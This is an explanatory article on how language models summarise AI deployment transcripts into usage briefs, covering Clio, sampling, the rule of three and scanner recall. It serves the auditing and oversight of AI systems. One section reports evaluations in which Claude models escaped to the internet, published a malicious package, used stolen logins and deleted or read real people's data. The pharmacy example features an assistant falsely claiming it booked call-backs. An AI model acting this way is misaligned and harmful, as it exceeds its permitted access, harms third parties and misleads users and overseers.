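# Using a language model to summarise its own deployment transcripts: how usage briefs are made, how they mislead, and how to check them

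## What a usage brief is and who relies on it

Companies that run AI assistants usually keep records of the conversations. A popular assistant produces far more text than any staff could read, so companies have begun to use language models to sort and summarise the records. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described one such system, Clio, in December 2024. OpenAI used another for a study of ChatGPT in 2025, and researchers at Google published another design in October 2026.

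A *transcript* is the stored record of one conversation or one run of an agent, which is a model that works through a task in several steps using other software. The transcript includes any tool calls, which are the commands the model sent, such as to a booking system, and the replies it received. A *usage brief* is a report that a model writes from many transcripts, describing how people use a system and how the system behaves. This definition is a bit loose. In Clio, a model sorts the material and also writes the category titles and descriptions, whereas Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, had a model classify the messages and then wrote the paper themselves. In both cases, the reader depends on a model's reading of text that usually no person has read.

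In an invented example, a pharmacy chain's online assistant takes customers' questions about opening hours, repeat prescriptions and medicines, and can book a call-back from a pharmacist. It holds 100,000 conversations in a month. The chain's staff then have the model that runs the assistant write a usage brief. According to the brief, customers asked about medicine doses in 4% of conversations. In 50 conversations, the assistant told the customer it had booked a call-back when it hadn't. The brief doesn't mention this, though anyone who opened those transcripts could see it, because they contain the assurance but no request to the booking system.

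### The model behind the brief

A brief is *self-generated* if the model that wrote it is the same as, or closely related to, the model that produced the transcripts. The pharmacy chain used the same model for both, which is the easy choice for a firm that already pays for that model.

At AI companies, the model that reads the transcripts is often a different model from the same family as the one that wrote the replies. ChatGPT has run on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-5 at various times, so whichever model OpenAI used to classify more than a year of messages cannot have written all the replies. Published reports can be unclear about this difference. In the January edition of its Economic Index, a series on AI and work, Anthropic (2026) explains that it generated its measures by asking Claude questions about Claude transcripts. Claude is a family of models, so that description fits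 a model reading its own conversations as well as one reading a predecessor's.

An unrelated model can also summarise the transcripts. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, ran their Claude-based system on WildChat, a public collection of conversations in which the assistant was not Claude. A firm can get the same separation by using another company's model to read its logs, but this means sending its customers' conversations to that company.

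The relationship between the summarising model and the deployed model matters because models tend to judge their own output, and that of similar models, more favourably than others do. This is called self-preference. A model summarising its own transcript might also miss the same things it missed during the conversation.

### Why people hand over the reading

The obvious reason to use a model is the volume of transcripts. Chatterji and colleagues report that by July 2025, 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, and that daily traffic had grown almost sixfold in the year to June. The pharmacy chain has far fewer conversations, but reading a month of them at two minutes each would still keep about twenty people busy full time. Tamkin and colleagues estimated in 2024 that running their system on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

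People could read a random sample of transcripts, so volume alone is a weaker reason to use a model than it seems. Someone who reads 500 of the pharmacy's transcripts will get a reasonable estimate of how often customers ask about doses, but has only about a one-in-five chance of finding any of the 50 phantom call-backs. Reading all or nearly all of the transcripts helps most with rare events like these, and only a machine can do that cheaply. Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026), in *Calliope*, the Google design, also note that new topics, software and news events steadily appear in such logs, so a list of categories drawn up last year will miss some of them.

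Privacy matters too, because people tell assistants about their health, their money and their employers' business, and most would rather the company's staff didn't read it. OpenAI's researchers never saw the content of a message. Software removed personal details, a model classified what remained, and the researchers worked from the classifications. This protects users much better than an open log would, though not perfectly. Tamkin and colleagues concede that formal privacy guarantees are hard to apply to a system that writes rich descriptions. A common safeguard is to drop any group of conversations below a minimum size, but Cohen and colleagues cite work in which this failed when used alone. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract private information from this kind of output.

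Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes an audit in which specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from released summaries. They identified nobody, though they did link one category to a popular open-source project. The result is reassuring about that release, which Anthropic's staff had also reviewed by hand, but less so about a brief that a firm generates quickly and emails to its staff without such review.

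The last reason to use a model is that reading transcripts is repetitive and sometimes distressing. A pharmacy's logs, for example, will include conversations about overdoses. Tamkin and colleagues treat this strain on human reviewers as an ethical problem in its own right.

### The readers

Safety teams use a brief as a list of leads. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the announcement that accompanied the paper, gives the example of a category titled “generate misleading content for campaign fundraising emails”. Authorised staff can follow a title like that to the individual accounts and decide whether to act. In September 2024 they found and removed a network of automated accounts producing spam to game search engines. No single conversation in the network broke the rules, so a reviewer reading them one by one would probably have cleared them all. The team also compared Clio's results with its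 existing filters and found that the filters had missed some harmful translation requests and wrongly flagged job seekers asking for help with their own CVs. At that time Anthropic did not let Clio's output trigger enforcement automatically. A person looked at the account first, so there was a fair chance of catching a false alarm in the brief before anybody lost an account.

Product teams use usage briefs to decide what to change. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a member of Anthropic's staff on how the company made Claude less prone to needless refusals. Staff looked at the topics Clio had found, then hired people to write training data on those topics and generated more by machine, without using the conversations themselves. If a topic was missing from the list, it would presumably have got no new data, and nobody would have had a reason to ask why.

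Executives and policymakers mostly want figures. The pharmacy's chief executive might put the 4% on a slide for the board. Anthropic (2026), in the March edition of the Economic Index, says the series is meant to give researchers and policymakers time to prepare for AI's economic effects, and OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* offers the company's data series, OpenAI Signals, to the same audience. Policymakers do use such research. In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Federal Reserve Governor Barr (2026) told business economists that AI can do, or may soon do, many economically valuable tasks, and a footnote to that sentence lists Anthropic's study of millions of Claude conversations. The footnote describes its sources as comparisons of job descriptions with assumptions about what AI could do, which doesn't really fit the Claude study,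 since it sorted things people had actually asked Claude for. The footnote also doesn't mention that a model did the sorting.

Figures repeated this widely look more certain than they are. Chatterji and colleagues put information-seeking at 24% of ChatGPT use by mid-2025, while the Signals series puts it at 18.3% for June 2025. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data*, both used the same classifier prompts. The paper sampled one message from each conversation and Signals sampled a fixed one million messages a month, which may account for some of the gap. An official who wants to know how much ChatGPT use resembles a web search can therefore cite either of two OpenAI figures.

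Outsiders have little to check usage briefs against. Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* quotes the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." Anthropic partly addressed this in spring 2026, when it let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigate their own questions using samples of about 250,000 conversations each. Like other outsiders, these groups received only categories and percentages.

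Users have recently begun to read briefs about their own use. In July 2026 Anthropic released Claude Reflect, a feature that summarises a person's use over a period of up to a year. Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) presents it as help with deciding when AI suits a task. The summary shows the user's main topics with percentages, their busiest hours, and suggestions for working differently. Users can also set quiet hours or reminders to take a break. Reflect leaves out incognito chats and any conversation connected to a health tool.

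The recap also leaves things out more subtly. According to Anthropic's help page *See your monthly recap*, distressing or sensitive topics never lead the summary and never carry a count or percentage. Someone who spent most of a month talking to Claude about a bereavement will therefore find a headline about something else. This is tactful and probably right for the purpose, since Anthropic acknowledges that even high-level summaries can reveal sensitive patterns (Axios, *Anthropic's Reflection*, 2026). But the most prominent topic in the recap may not be the one the user discussed most. Anthropic also warns that the proportions and narrative can occasionally be inaccurate, though users are well placed to spot errors because they took part in the conversations.

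### Omissions and false statements

A brief can leave out something important (an *omission*) or state something that the transcripts do not support. People who study summaries call a summary *faithful* when its source supports everything it states. A faithful summary can still have omissions. The pharmacy brief, for example, could be faithful in every line and still lack the fact its reader most needed.

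The brief omitted the 50 phantom call-backs. It would have contained a false statement if the model had counted questions about pack sizes as questions about doses, making the 4% too high. Ordinary design choices can cause both omissions and false statements. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai span several topics, but its system assigns each conversation to a single group, so a second topic can be left out. The same system can also produce a false statement when someone words a question badly, because the model will answer the question as written for every conversation.

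A reader who has only the brief can't detect either error. Because the pharmacy's brief leaves out the call-backs, it reads exactly as it would if every call-back had been real. The inflated percentage is just as hard to spot, since 4% and 3% both look plausible. A careful reader may catch a contradiction or an absurd number, but will miss plausible errors.

The way to check a brief is to read the transcripts, but privacy rules often forbid it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* reports that badly sorted categories are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. The outside groups tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the text, but some questions that had worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic. Anthropic withdrew Oxford's results for one question because staff “strongly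 suspected” that the question's wording had misled the model. They could not check, because Anthropic's own employees do not see the conversations either when they use the tool for research.

The pharmacy chain is better placed because some of its staff may be entitled to open the logs. They can check a false statement in the brief against the transcripts, but to find an omission they must already have a question in mind, in this case whether the promised call-backs exist. Nothing in the brief gives them a reason to ask that.

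## Choosing the question and the conversations to summarise

The pharmacy chain's staff asked for a brief on a month of conversations without first deciding what they wanted to know. A model given that request will mostly describe the most common topics. Such a brief is useful if the staff want to know roughly how many customers ask about doses, but it's a poor way to find 50 phantom call-backs.

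The staff might want to know how common something is, what unexpected things the logs contain, whether a particular rare event happened, or whether something never happened. A design that suits one of these questions can be nearly useless for another.

### Four questions

To find out how common dose questions are, the staff need a clear definition of a dose question and a random sample, which needn't be huge. With 5,000 conversations, an estimate of 4% has a margin of error of about half a percentage point. That margin covers only random sampling error and excludes any mistakes the model makes in sorting the conversations.

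Staff who are looking for surprises can't write the categories in advance, so they need a method that groups whatever is there. In October 2024, after Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, Tamkin and colleagues used Clio this way because they didn't expect to foresee every misuse. Broad coverage matters more here than exact percentages. If the sample contains no conversations in Polish, staff won't find a fault that affects only Polish speakers. They also can never be sure they have found everything.

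Finding out whether the assistant ever promised a call-back without booking it is a search problem. One confirmed case is enough to show that it did, so the staff should search as many conversations as they can and accept false alarms, provided somebody checks them.

Showing that an assistant never did something is much harder. To tell a regulator that its assistant never recommended an overdose, the chain would have to search every relevant conversation with a method that almost never misses such advice. Tamkin and colleagues concede that Clio can't conclusively prove that a behaviour is absent. They also consider it no use for finding a single example of extreme misuse, because it reports only patterns that run across many conversations. If a brief from such a system doesn't mention overdose advice, the chief executive has learned very little about whether the assistant gave any.

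The staff will have to turn their question into something a person or a program can look for. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, recommend reading some transcripts first. In their example, a model had done unexpectedly badly on cybersecurity tasks. They read a few low-scoring runs, noticed that the model had sometimes declined to continue, and then narrowed their question to refusals. For the pharmacy, "is the assistant reliable?" might become "does the assistant tell a customer that a call-back is booked when the transcript contains no request to the booking system?"

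### The sampling frame

The *sampling frame* is the set of transcripts that the sample comes from. A brief provides no evidence about conversations outside the frame, however large the sample.

Clio's published results cover individuals using the Free and Pro versions of Claude.ai. Tamkin and colleagues excluded Team and Enterprise accounts, everyone who reaches Claude through the API (the interface other companies' software uses to call the model), and customers with Zero Retention agreements, whose conversations Anthropic agrees not to keep. Their finding that web and mobile development made up over 10% of conversations therefore describes only those Free and Pro users. If the pharmacy's assistant ran on Claude through the API, none of its 100,000 conversations could have appeared in those results. Anthropic's safety staff also ran Clio on part of the API traffic, but the company kept those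 results internal.

The choice of frame can change the results a great deal. When the same researchers ran Clio on WildChat, they found many requests to write prompts for an image generator. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection from a site where people compare models, they found more users testing what a model would agree to do. Coding was common in both collections and on Claude.ai, but someone who saw only one of the three would get a skewed idea of what people want from an assistant.

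Agents' transcripts can have another gap, because an agent can hand part of a task to a *subagent*, a separate run of a model that may have its own log. Tamkin and colleagues don't list subagent logs among their exclusions, and in 2024 they were mainly studying chat. A firm that summarises agents' work today needs to check where those logs go. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant passes bookings to a subagent and the staff collect only the customer-facing conversations. Every promised call-back would then look as if it had never been booked, because the request to the booking system would be in the subagent's log.

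Preparing the data can also narrow the set of conversations available to summarise. Dubois and colleagues removed empty and incomplete runs before their analysis, which is sensible when comparing models on a test. But a customer service conversation may be incomplete because it crashed or because the customer gave up in frustration, and a firm looking for faults would want to keep it.

The dates sampled matter too. Clio's figures on general use come from one million conversations over eight days in October 2024. If the pharmacy sampled only the first week of the month and its booking system failed one afternoon in the third week, a larger sample from the first week still wouldn't include any conversations from that afternoon.

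The staff also have to decide whether to sample conversations or individual replies. Tamkin and colleagues drew conversations at random to measure general use, so long and short conversations had the same chance of selection. To compare languages, they sampled Claude's individual replies and then removed duplicates from the same conversation. With this method, a conversation with twenty replies is about ten times as likely to be included as one with two. Clio also processed each of these transcripts only up to the last sampled reply. That probably does little harm when the question is which topics people discuss in Japanese, but it would be a bad way to look for phantom call-backs, because the false assurance may well come at the end of the conversation, after the cut-off.

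### The chance of missing a rare event

Suppose the staff draw 5,000 of the month's 100,000 conversations at random. The 50 phantom call-backs are 0.05% of the total, so a sample of this size would contain 2.5 of them on average, but it may contain none.

If p is the share of conversations with the fault, each draw misses it with probability 1 − p. For n draws to miss it every time, the probability is

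(1 − p)^n

With p = 0.0005 and n = 5,000, this comes to about 0.082, or 8%. The formula treats the draws as independent, but the staff wouldn't draw the same conversation twice, so the exact figure is nearer 7.7%, a difference that hardly matters here. So there is roughly a one-in-twelve chance that the sample contains no phantom call-backs, in which case even a model that made no mistakes would miss them.

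The same formula gives a limit on what the staff can conclude when they find nothing. They can ask how high the true rate could be before an empty sample became really surprising, conventionally a result with a probability of 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, if 5,000 conversations contain no case, the staff can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/5,000, or 0.06%. There could still have been up to 60 phantom call-backs over the whole month, which is more than actually happened. The staff can also use the rule to choose a sample size. For a 95% chance of drawing at least one case of something that happens in 0.05% of conversations, they need about 3/0.0005, or 6,000, conversations.

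This assumes that whoever examines the sample recognises every case in it. A *scanner*, an automated check that looks for one defined signal in each transcript, usually won't. Its *recall* is the share of true cases that it flags. If recall is r, each draw produces a detected case with probability p × r, and the limit becomes

p ≈ 3/(n × r)

With a recall of 0.6, finding no phantom call-backs in 5,000 conversations rules out only rates above 0.1%, or 100 in the month. The chance of finding none of the phantom call-backs that did occur that month rises from 8% to about 22%.

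The correction works only if the staff know the scanner's recall for this fault. A scanner that reads what the assistant wrote but skips the tool calls can't distinguish a phantom call-back from a real one. Its recall may be close to zero, in which case an empty result sets no useful limit on how common the fault is.

A firm the size of the pharmacy chain can usually afford to have a model read every conversation. Sampling is harder to avoid when people have to read them, or when a service handles billions of messages.

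### Random, stratified and filtered samples

In a random sample, every conversation has the same chance of being selected. In a stratified sample, the staff divide the conversations into groups, then decide how many to draw from each. A keyword-filtered sample includes only conversations that contain certain words.

| Sample | How common is X? | What did nobody expect? | Did rare event Y happen? | Is Z absent? |
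|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Yes, with a margin of error | Finds fairly common surprises | Often misses it | Gives an upper limit of about 3/n |
| Stratified | Yes, after reweighting | Finds more in the groups sampled heavily | Good chance if Y falls in one of those groups | Gives an upper limit for each group |
| Keyword-filtered | No, except as a rough minimum once somebody checks the hits | Poor, since somebody had to think of the words | Yes, if a case contains the words | No, since cases may use other words |

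Stratifying can help a lot with rare events. Suppose 5,000 of the pharmacy's 100,000 conversations mention call-backs, and these include all 50 phantom call-backs. The staff keep the same total sample size as before, but draw 2,500 conversations from this group and 2,500 from the other 95,000. They can now expect to find about 25 phantom call-backs instead of 2.5, and the chance of finding none is practically zero.

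They have to correct for the imbalance before they report a percentage. Twenty-five cases in a sample of 5,000 is 0.5%, ten times the true rate. To estimate the true number of cases, they multiply the 1% rate found in the call-back group by that group's 5,000 conversations, which gives 50. The estimate for dose questions also becomes slightly less precise, with a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points instead of 0.5, because fewer of the sampled conversations come from the large group.

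Dubois and colleagues recommend this kind of oversampling for rare but important categories, such as mental health crises. They also suggest looking at runs that hit a limit, returned an error, or succeeded suspiciously fast. These selections are useful for finding faults, but a model that writes a brief from one without knowing how it was chosen will probably describe the system as much worse than it is.

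A keyword filter costs even less to run and can cover every transcript, but somebody has to guess the wording. Dubois and colleagues began looking for refusals by searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". They found a few cases, but when they reviewed the results by hand, they saw that models refused in many ways and that some clear refusals contained no obvious keyword. Similarly, if the pharmacy searched for "call-back", it would miss a transcript in which the assistant had written that someone would ring in the morning.

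A model can do the filtering instead. Before the 2024 US elections, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude 3 Haiku, a small model of the time, answer yes or no to whether each conversation related to US politics or voting, “even if only loosely”, then ran Clio on those that passed. The loose wording lets in plenty of harmless material, which is acceptable when the next stage can sort it out. But conversations that a filter wrongly rejects never reach the next stage, so Dubois and colleagues advise reviewing a sample of what a scanner did *not* flag. That sample also lets staff estimate the scanner's recall.

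### Anthropic's search through its own transcripts

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment. This prompted Anthropic to check whether Claude had ever reached the internet when it shouldn't have. The company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations, which included no customer conversations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports three incidents in which Claude broke into the systems of real organisations.

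The evaluations were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts and stopped when it identified them as real. Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failure, but has since revised that reading.

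Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs. The scan covered only the runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have had internet access. To work through the material quickly, the company had used an agent to search it, and the agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have had internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, which was to investigate the incidents independently. They scanned these transcripts and found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

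CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says* reports that in that run Claude accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to quit eight times, but another configuration error prevented it. It then found a third party's machine, apparently mistook it for part of the exercise, broke in with a password it had identified and read someone's personal information. The session ended only when Claude reached its usage limit.

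The search missed the fourth incident because Anthropic hadn't included the relevant transcripts in the set to be scanned, so a better scanner couldn't have found it. The first scan also depended on a belief about which tests had internet access, and the incidents had happened because people were wrong about that. A firm can reduce the risk of leaving out relevant transcripts by checking its collection against a separate record. The pharmacy, for instance, could compare the number of transcripts with the number of chat sessions its web server counted.

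Random sampling would have done worse. The first three incidents involved six runs, because Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four of them. A random sample of 5,000 of the 141,000 runs would have missed all six about four times in five. Yet according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), before July the company monitored some high-risk evaluations but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact. The January run went unnoticed for about seven months.

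After finding it, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training exercises and subagent logs. Anthropic lists no customer conversations among them, so the result is weak evidence of how Claude behaves with customers. A first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2% of the total, that showed signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. Claude then reviewed those. The scan found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) wrongly presents the four incidents as discoveries made by this scan.

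That is quite good evidence, since the company searched the whole collection and its first stage suited the problem, because a model can hardly attack a website without some address appearing in its log. It is weaker evidence that there were no other incidents. The scan found all four known incidents, but a scan that catches only half of all incidents would still catch any particular four about one time in sixteen, and the designers knew what these four looked like.

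Spot checks on the unflagged transcripts would not establish the claim either. If somebody read 3,000 of the remaining 472 million and found nothing, the rule of three would exclude only rates above 0.1%, so there could still be up to about 470,000 cases. At this scale, the claim has to rest on the argument that an incident would leave an address in the log, and on Claude's ability to recognise an incident when it reads one.

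Anthropic's finding of no other serious cases also doesn't cover every test of Claude. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests, where the model had internet access by design. Anthropic plans to assess those transcripts separately.

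## Turning conversations into a brief, step by step

Once the pharmacy's staff have a question and a sample, they need to reduce 100,000 conversations to a few pages. At about 1,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), a month of conversations comes to 100 million tokens, too many for a model to read at once. The usual solution is to have a model write a short description of each conversation separately, then work from those descriptions. Anything a description leaves out is also missing from every later step.

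Clio is a good place to start because Tamkin and colleagues published most of its prompts and settings, and because later designs have borrowed from it.

### Clio, stage by stage

Clio first puts each transcript into a standard format. It handles tool calls specially during this step, but the paper doesn't explain how. A firm that copies the design should check how its own version handles them. If the formatting drops the requests to the booking system, a phantom call-back will look the same as a real one in every later stage.

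The next step is facet extraction. A *facet* is one attribute of a conversation, such as the task requested or the language used. A program can compute simple facets like the number of turns. For the rest, Tamkin and colleagues asked Claude 3 Haiku questions about each conversation. For open-ended questions, such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?", they told it to answer in English, in at most two sentences, without names or other proper nouns. They also asked it to score how concerning the conversation was from 1 to 5.

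The facet question probably shapes the brief more than anything else the analyst chooses. If the staff ask about requests, Haiku would summarise a phantom call-back in much the same way as a real one, saying that the user asked for a call-back from a pharmacist. The false assurance would be lost at this first stage because nobody had asked about it. The staff could instead ask what the assistant claimed to have done and whether the tool calls confirm it, but then they would learn less about what customers wanted. Clio can extract several facets from each conversation, but it groups conversations by only one, so the staff might need two runs.

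Clio then turns each summary into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, produces 768 numbers per summary. Because Clio embeds the summary instead of the whole conversation, conversations with the same content but a different form end up close together. A conversation in which a customer takes twenty messages to order a repeat prescription ends up near one that takes two. Which conversations count as similar also depends on the facet question. If the staff asked about customers' tone, an angry question about opening hours would end up near an angry question about antibiotics.

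To group the embeddings, Clio uses a standard algorithm called k-means. The analyst chooses a number, k. The algorithm places k centres among the embeddings, assigns each conversation to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its conversations, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. The aim is to make this total small:

Σ ‖eᵢ − c(i)‖²

Here eᵢ is the embedding of summary i, c(i) is the centre of the group it belongs to, and the sum runs over all the conversations. The conversations around one centre form a *cluster*. Every conversation goes into exactly one cluster, however badly it fits. Tamkin and colleagues found that k-means worked surprisingly well, even though topics of conversation blend into each other.

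With k set to 10, the pharmacy's clusters would average about 10,000 conversations, and one might cover everything to do with medicines. Raising k to 1,000 would reduce the average to 100, and questions about children's ibuprofen might then have their own cluster. A large k makes rare topics more likely to show up, but it also produces several clusters on nearly the same subject. To count all the dose questions, someone would have to find every relevant cluster and add up the totals. Anthropic keeps its own values of k secret because an abuser could use them to work out how much coordinated activity would fit inside a larger cluster without forming a separate one.

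Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few separate accounts, so it would discard a cluster of a thousand conversations from one account. This rule protects privacy, but the minimum size the analyst chooses also limits how rare a reported pattern can be.

A larger model then names the clusters. For each one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received 50 random summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 nearest summaries from outside it. It wrote a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words, which had to reflect most of the summaries and distinguish the cluster from its neighbours. Sonnet saw only Haiku's summaries at this stage, not the conversations. Suppose the staff had asked the better facet question and the 50 phantom call-backs still landed in a cluster with 350 real ones. Sonnet would see about six of them among its 50 summaries from the cluster, but a name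 that reflects most of the summaries would still be something like "Book a pharmacist call-back", and the description might not mention the problem either.

A list of 1,000 clusters is still too long to read, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. The analyst chooses how many levels to have and how many categories to put at the top. For L levels, the number of clusters shrinks from each level to the next by the same factor:

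n(next level) / n(this level) = (n(top) / n(base))^(1/(L − 1))

With 1,000 base clusters, 10 top categories and three levels, the factor is (10/1,000)^(1/2), or 0.1, so the middle level has 100 clusters. To build a level, Clio embeds the names and descriptions of the clusters below and divides them into neighbourhoods of about 40, since the full list might not fit in one prompt. Claude proposes broader categories for each neighbourhood, merges the duplicates and assigns every cluster to a parent. Clio lists the possible parents in random order so that their position doesn't bias the choice. Finally, Claude renames each parent to match the clusters assigned to it.

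The last stage is a privacy audit. A model reads each cluster's description and removes any that contain private information. Tamkin and colleagues measured the effect of the whole sequence on 5,000 conversations, using a scale from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody). About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries, and no cluster description scored below 4. A model gave these scores too, although the researchers had tested it separately on examples with known answers.

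For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off both the audit and the minimum sizes, because a single account may be what the staff are looking for. So two Clio reports on the same conversations can differ a lot depending on who asked for them.

Analysts read the results as a map or a tree, and can colour the clusters by another facet, such as language or the share of refusals. The pharmacy's staff could use the second question this way, grouping conversations by what customers wanted and then colouring the clusters by how often the assistant claimed something that the tool calls don't support. The call-back cluster would stand out despite its harmless name.

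### One conversation on its way to the top

The Clio paper includes several examples from WildChat. In one of them, a player of Jailbreak, a game on the Roblox platform, asked why their crew would want to play ranked three-against-three matches while the top crews were online, compared with when they weren't. The player asked the assistant to leave out generic answers about improving skills. The conversation went through Clio like this:

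- Summary: the user wanted reasons for their crew to play ranked matches against top crews in Jailbreak, beyond generic skill improvement.
- Base cluster: "Advise on competitive gaming strategies and rankings"
- Intermediate cluster: "Analyze competitive gaming and sports business strategies"
- Top cluster: "Create and analyze diverse media content and entertainment"

The summary is good, but it leaves out the comparison with times when the top crews are offline, which was half the question. It also names the game, which breaks the prompt's rule against proper nouns. The base cluster still describes the conversation fairly. The intermediate cluster adds sports business, which is unrelated. The top-level cluster is about creating or analysing media, which the player wasn't doing, so nobody could guess from it what the player had asked.

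The same thing happened when one user asked how to reduce the load on a graphics processor while training a language model, and another asked about ideas that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real". Both conversations ended up under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". Top-level categories need to be broad, so this isn't exactly a malfunction. But charts usually show the top-level categories, and someone reading a percentage for "media content and entertainment" would probably not think of gaming tactics.

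### The price of a run

The estimate of $48.81 for 100,000 conversations assumes 1,000 clusters, an average conversation of 1,000 tokens, and a 300-token prompt and 100-token summary for each conversation. Haiku reads 130 million tokens and writes 10 million, which cost $45.00 at 2024 prices. Labelling the clusters with Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds $3.75, and building the hierarchy adds $0.06.

The labelling figure looks too low. It allows 1,000 input tokens per cluster, but Sonnet receives 100 summaries of 100 tokens each, or 10,000 tokens. Correcting this raises the cost of labelling to about $31 and the total to about $76. The six cents for the hierarchy also seems too low, because Claude assigns clusters to their parents one at a time. Even so, a run costs far less than paying people to read.

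Reading and summarising the conversations is still the largest cost, at $45 of the corrected $76, so the total grows with their length and with the number of questions. Each extra facet that needs a model could add as much as $45 if the model rereads every conversation. A firm can save money by cutting facets, but dropping the one about the assistant's claims is a false economy.

### Summaries of summaries

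Clio shows patterns across many users. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes a system Anthropic built to study one user closely, which Clio isn't designed to do. Anthropic had just given Claude the ability to operate a computer, and some kinds of abuse can't be seen in a single request. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. Telling the difference requires looking at many of the user's requests together.

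The system first condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and screenshots, into a summary of a few hundred tokens, with fixed fields for the user's intent, any real-world outcomes, and details such as the languages used. A model then reads up to several hundred of these summaries at once, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report breaks the use down by type, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions. A reviewer who finds the report worrying reads the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The random sample is a sensible precaution because the model chose the citations and could have chosen ones that fit its account.

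The analyst has to decide what the summary records. A field for real-world outcomes would help the pharmacy, because a model filling it in for a call-back that was never booked would have to look for evidence of a booking. Clio's question is about the user's request, so the model can answer it without looking for that evidence.

The analyst also decides which summaries go together. Grouping by user makes sense for catching abusers, but another grouping would suit the pharmacy better. A customer who got a phantom call-back probably had only one or two conversations that month, so no report would contain more than one or two odd cases. If the booking system had failed for an afternoon and the staff grouped conversations by hour, one report might contain dozens of odd cases, and the model would be much more likely to detect the problem. At 300 summaries to a report, though, the month would produce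 more than 300 reports. Somebody would have to read them or have a model summarise them, which would lose more detail.

Sumers and colleagues also gave the model a list of harms, sorted into tiers with examples, and it assigned each report to a tier. Staff used the tiers to decide what to review. They also prompted the model to flag obviously harmful use that wasn't on the list, and it flagged attempts to buy components for explosives. This makes the design less restricted to listed harms than an ordinary classifier, but the list still influences what the model reports. For example, a list about spam and fraud does little to prompt the model to report that an assistant is making promises it doesn't keep.

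Anthropic restricts access to these summaries the same way it restricts access to the original text, and only its safeguards team uses the system. Under that rule, the pharmacy could give such reports to the few people allowed to open the logs, but couldn't email them to every branch manager.

Long transcripts make this design more expensive. At the Haiku price in the Clio estimate, reading 100,000 transcripts of 100,000 tokens each would cost $2,500 for input alone. That is modest for a large company, but a smaller one might consider sampling.

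### Categories written in advance

*How People Use ChatGPT* used predefined categories rather than deriving them from the data. Chatterji and colleagues adapted a list that OpenAI already used internally, with 24 categories, and had a model assign each sampled message to one of them. They then grouped the 24 into seven topics, such as Writing and Practical Guidance. Separate prompts sorted the same messages in other ways, for example by whether they related to paid work.

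GPT-5 mini did most of this sorting. The researchers gave it each message with the ten before it, because many messages make no sense alone. In the paper's example, a user asks for three cultural activities to do with teenagers and later writes only "10 more". The researchers cut messages off at 5,000 characters because they worried that long inputs would make the classification less consistent.

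This method is easy to explain and good for tracking changes. Writing fell from 36% of messages in July 2024 to 24% a year later, and readers can compare the two figures because the definition stayed the same. A new Clio run would produce new clusters with new names, so the pharmacy couldn't directly compare October's clusters with November's. It could, however, cluster both months together and then split the results by date.

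The drawback is that the person who writes the categories decides in advance what the brief can report. If the pharmacy borrowed OpenAI's list, it would get no figure for dose questions. Some would go under "Specific Info" and others under "Health, Fitness, Beauty, or Self-Care", alongside questions about gym routines and skin care. Chatterji and colleagues separate the two topics by whether the answer depends on the user, so "what is the maximum daily dose of ibuprofen?" goes under "Specific Info" and "how much can I take with my kidney trouble?" goes under the health category. That distinction is reasonable for a study of ChatGPT, but a pharmacist would want both questions counted together.

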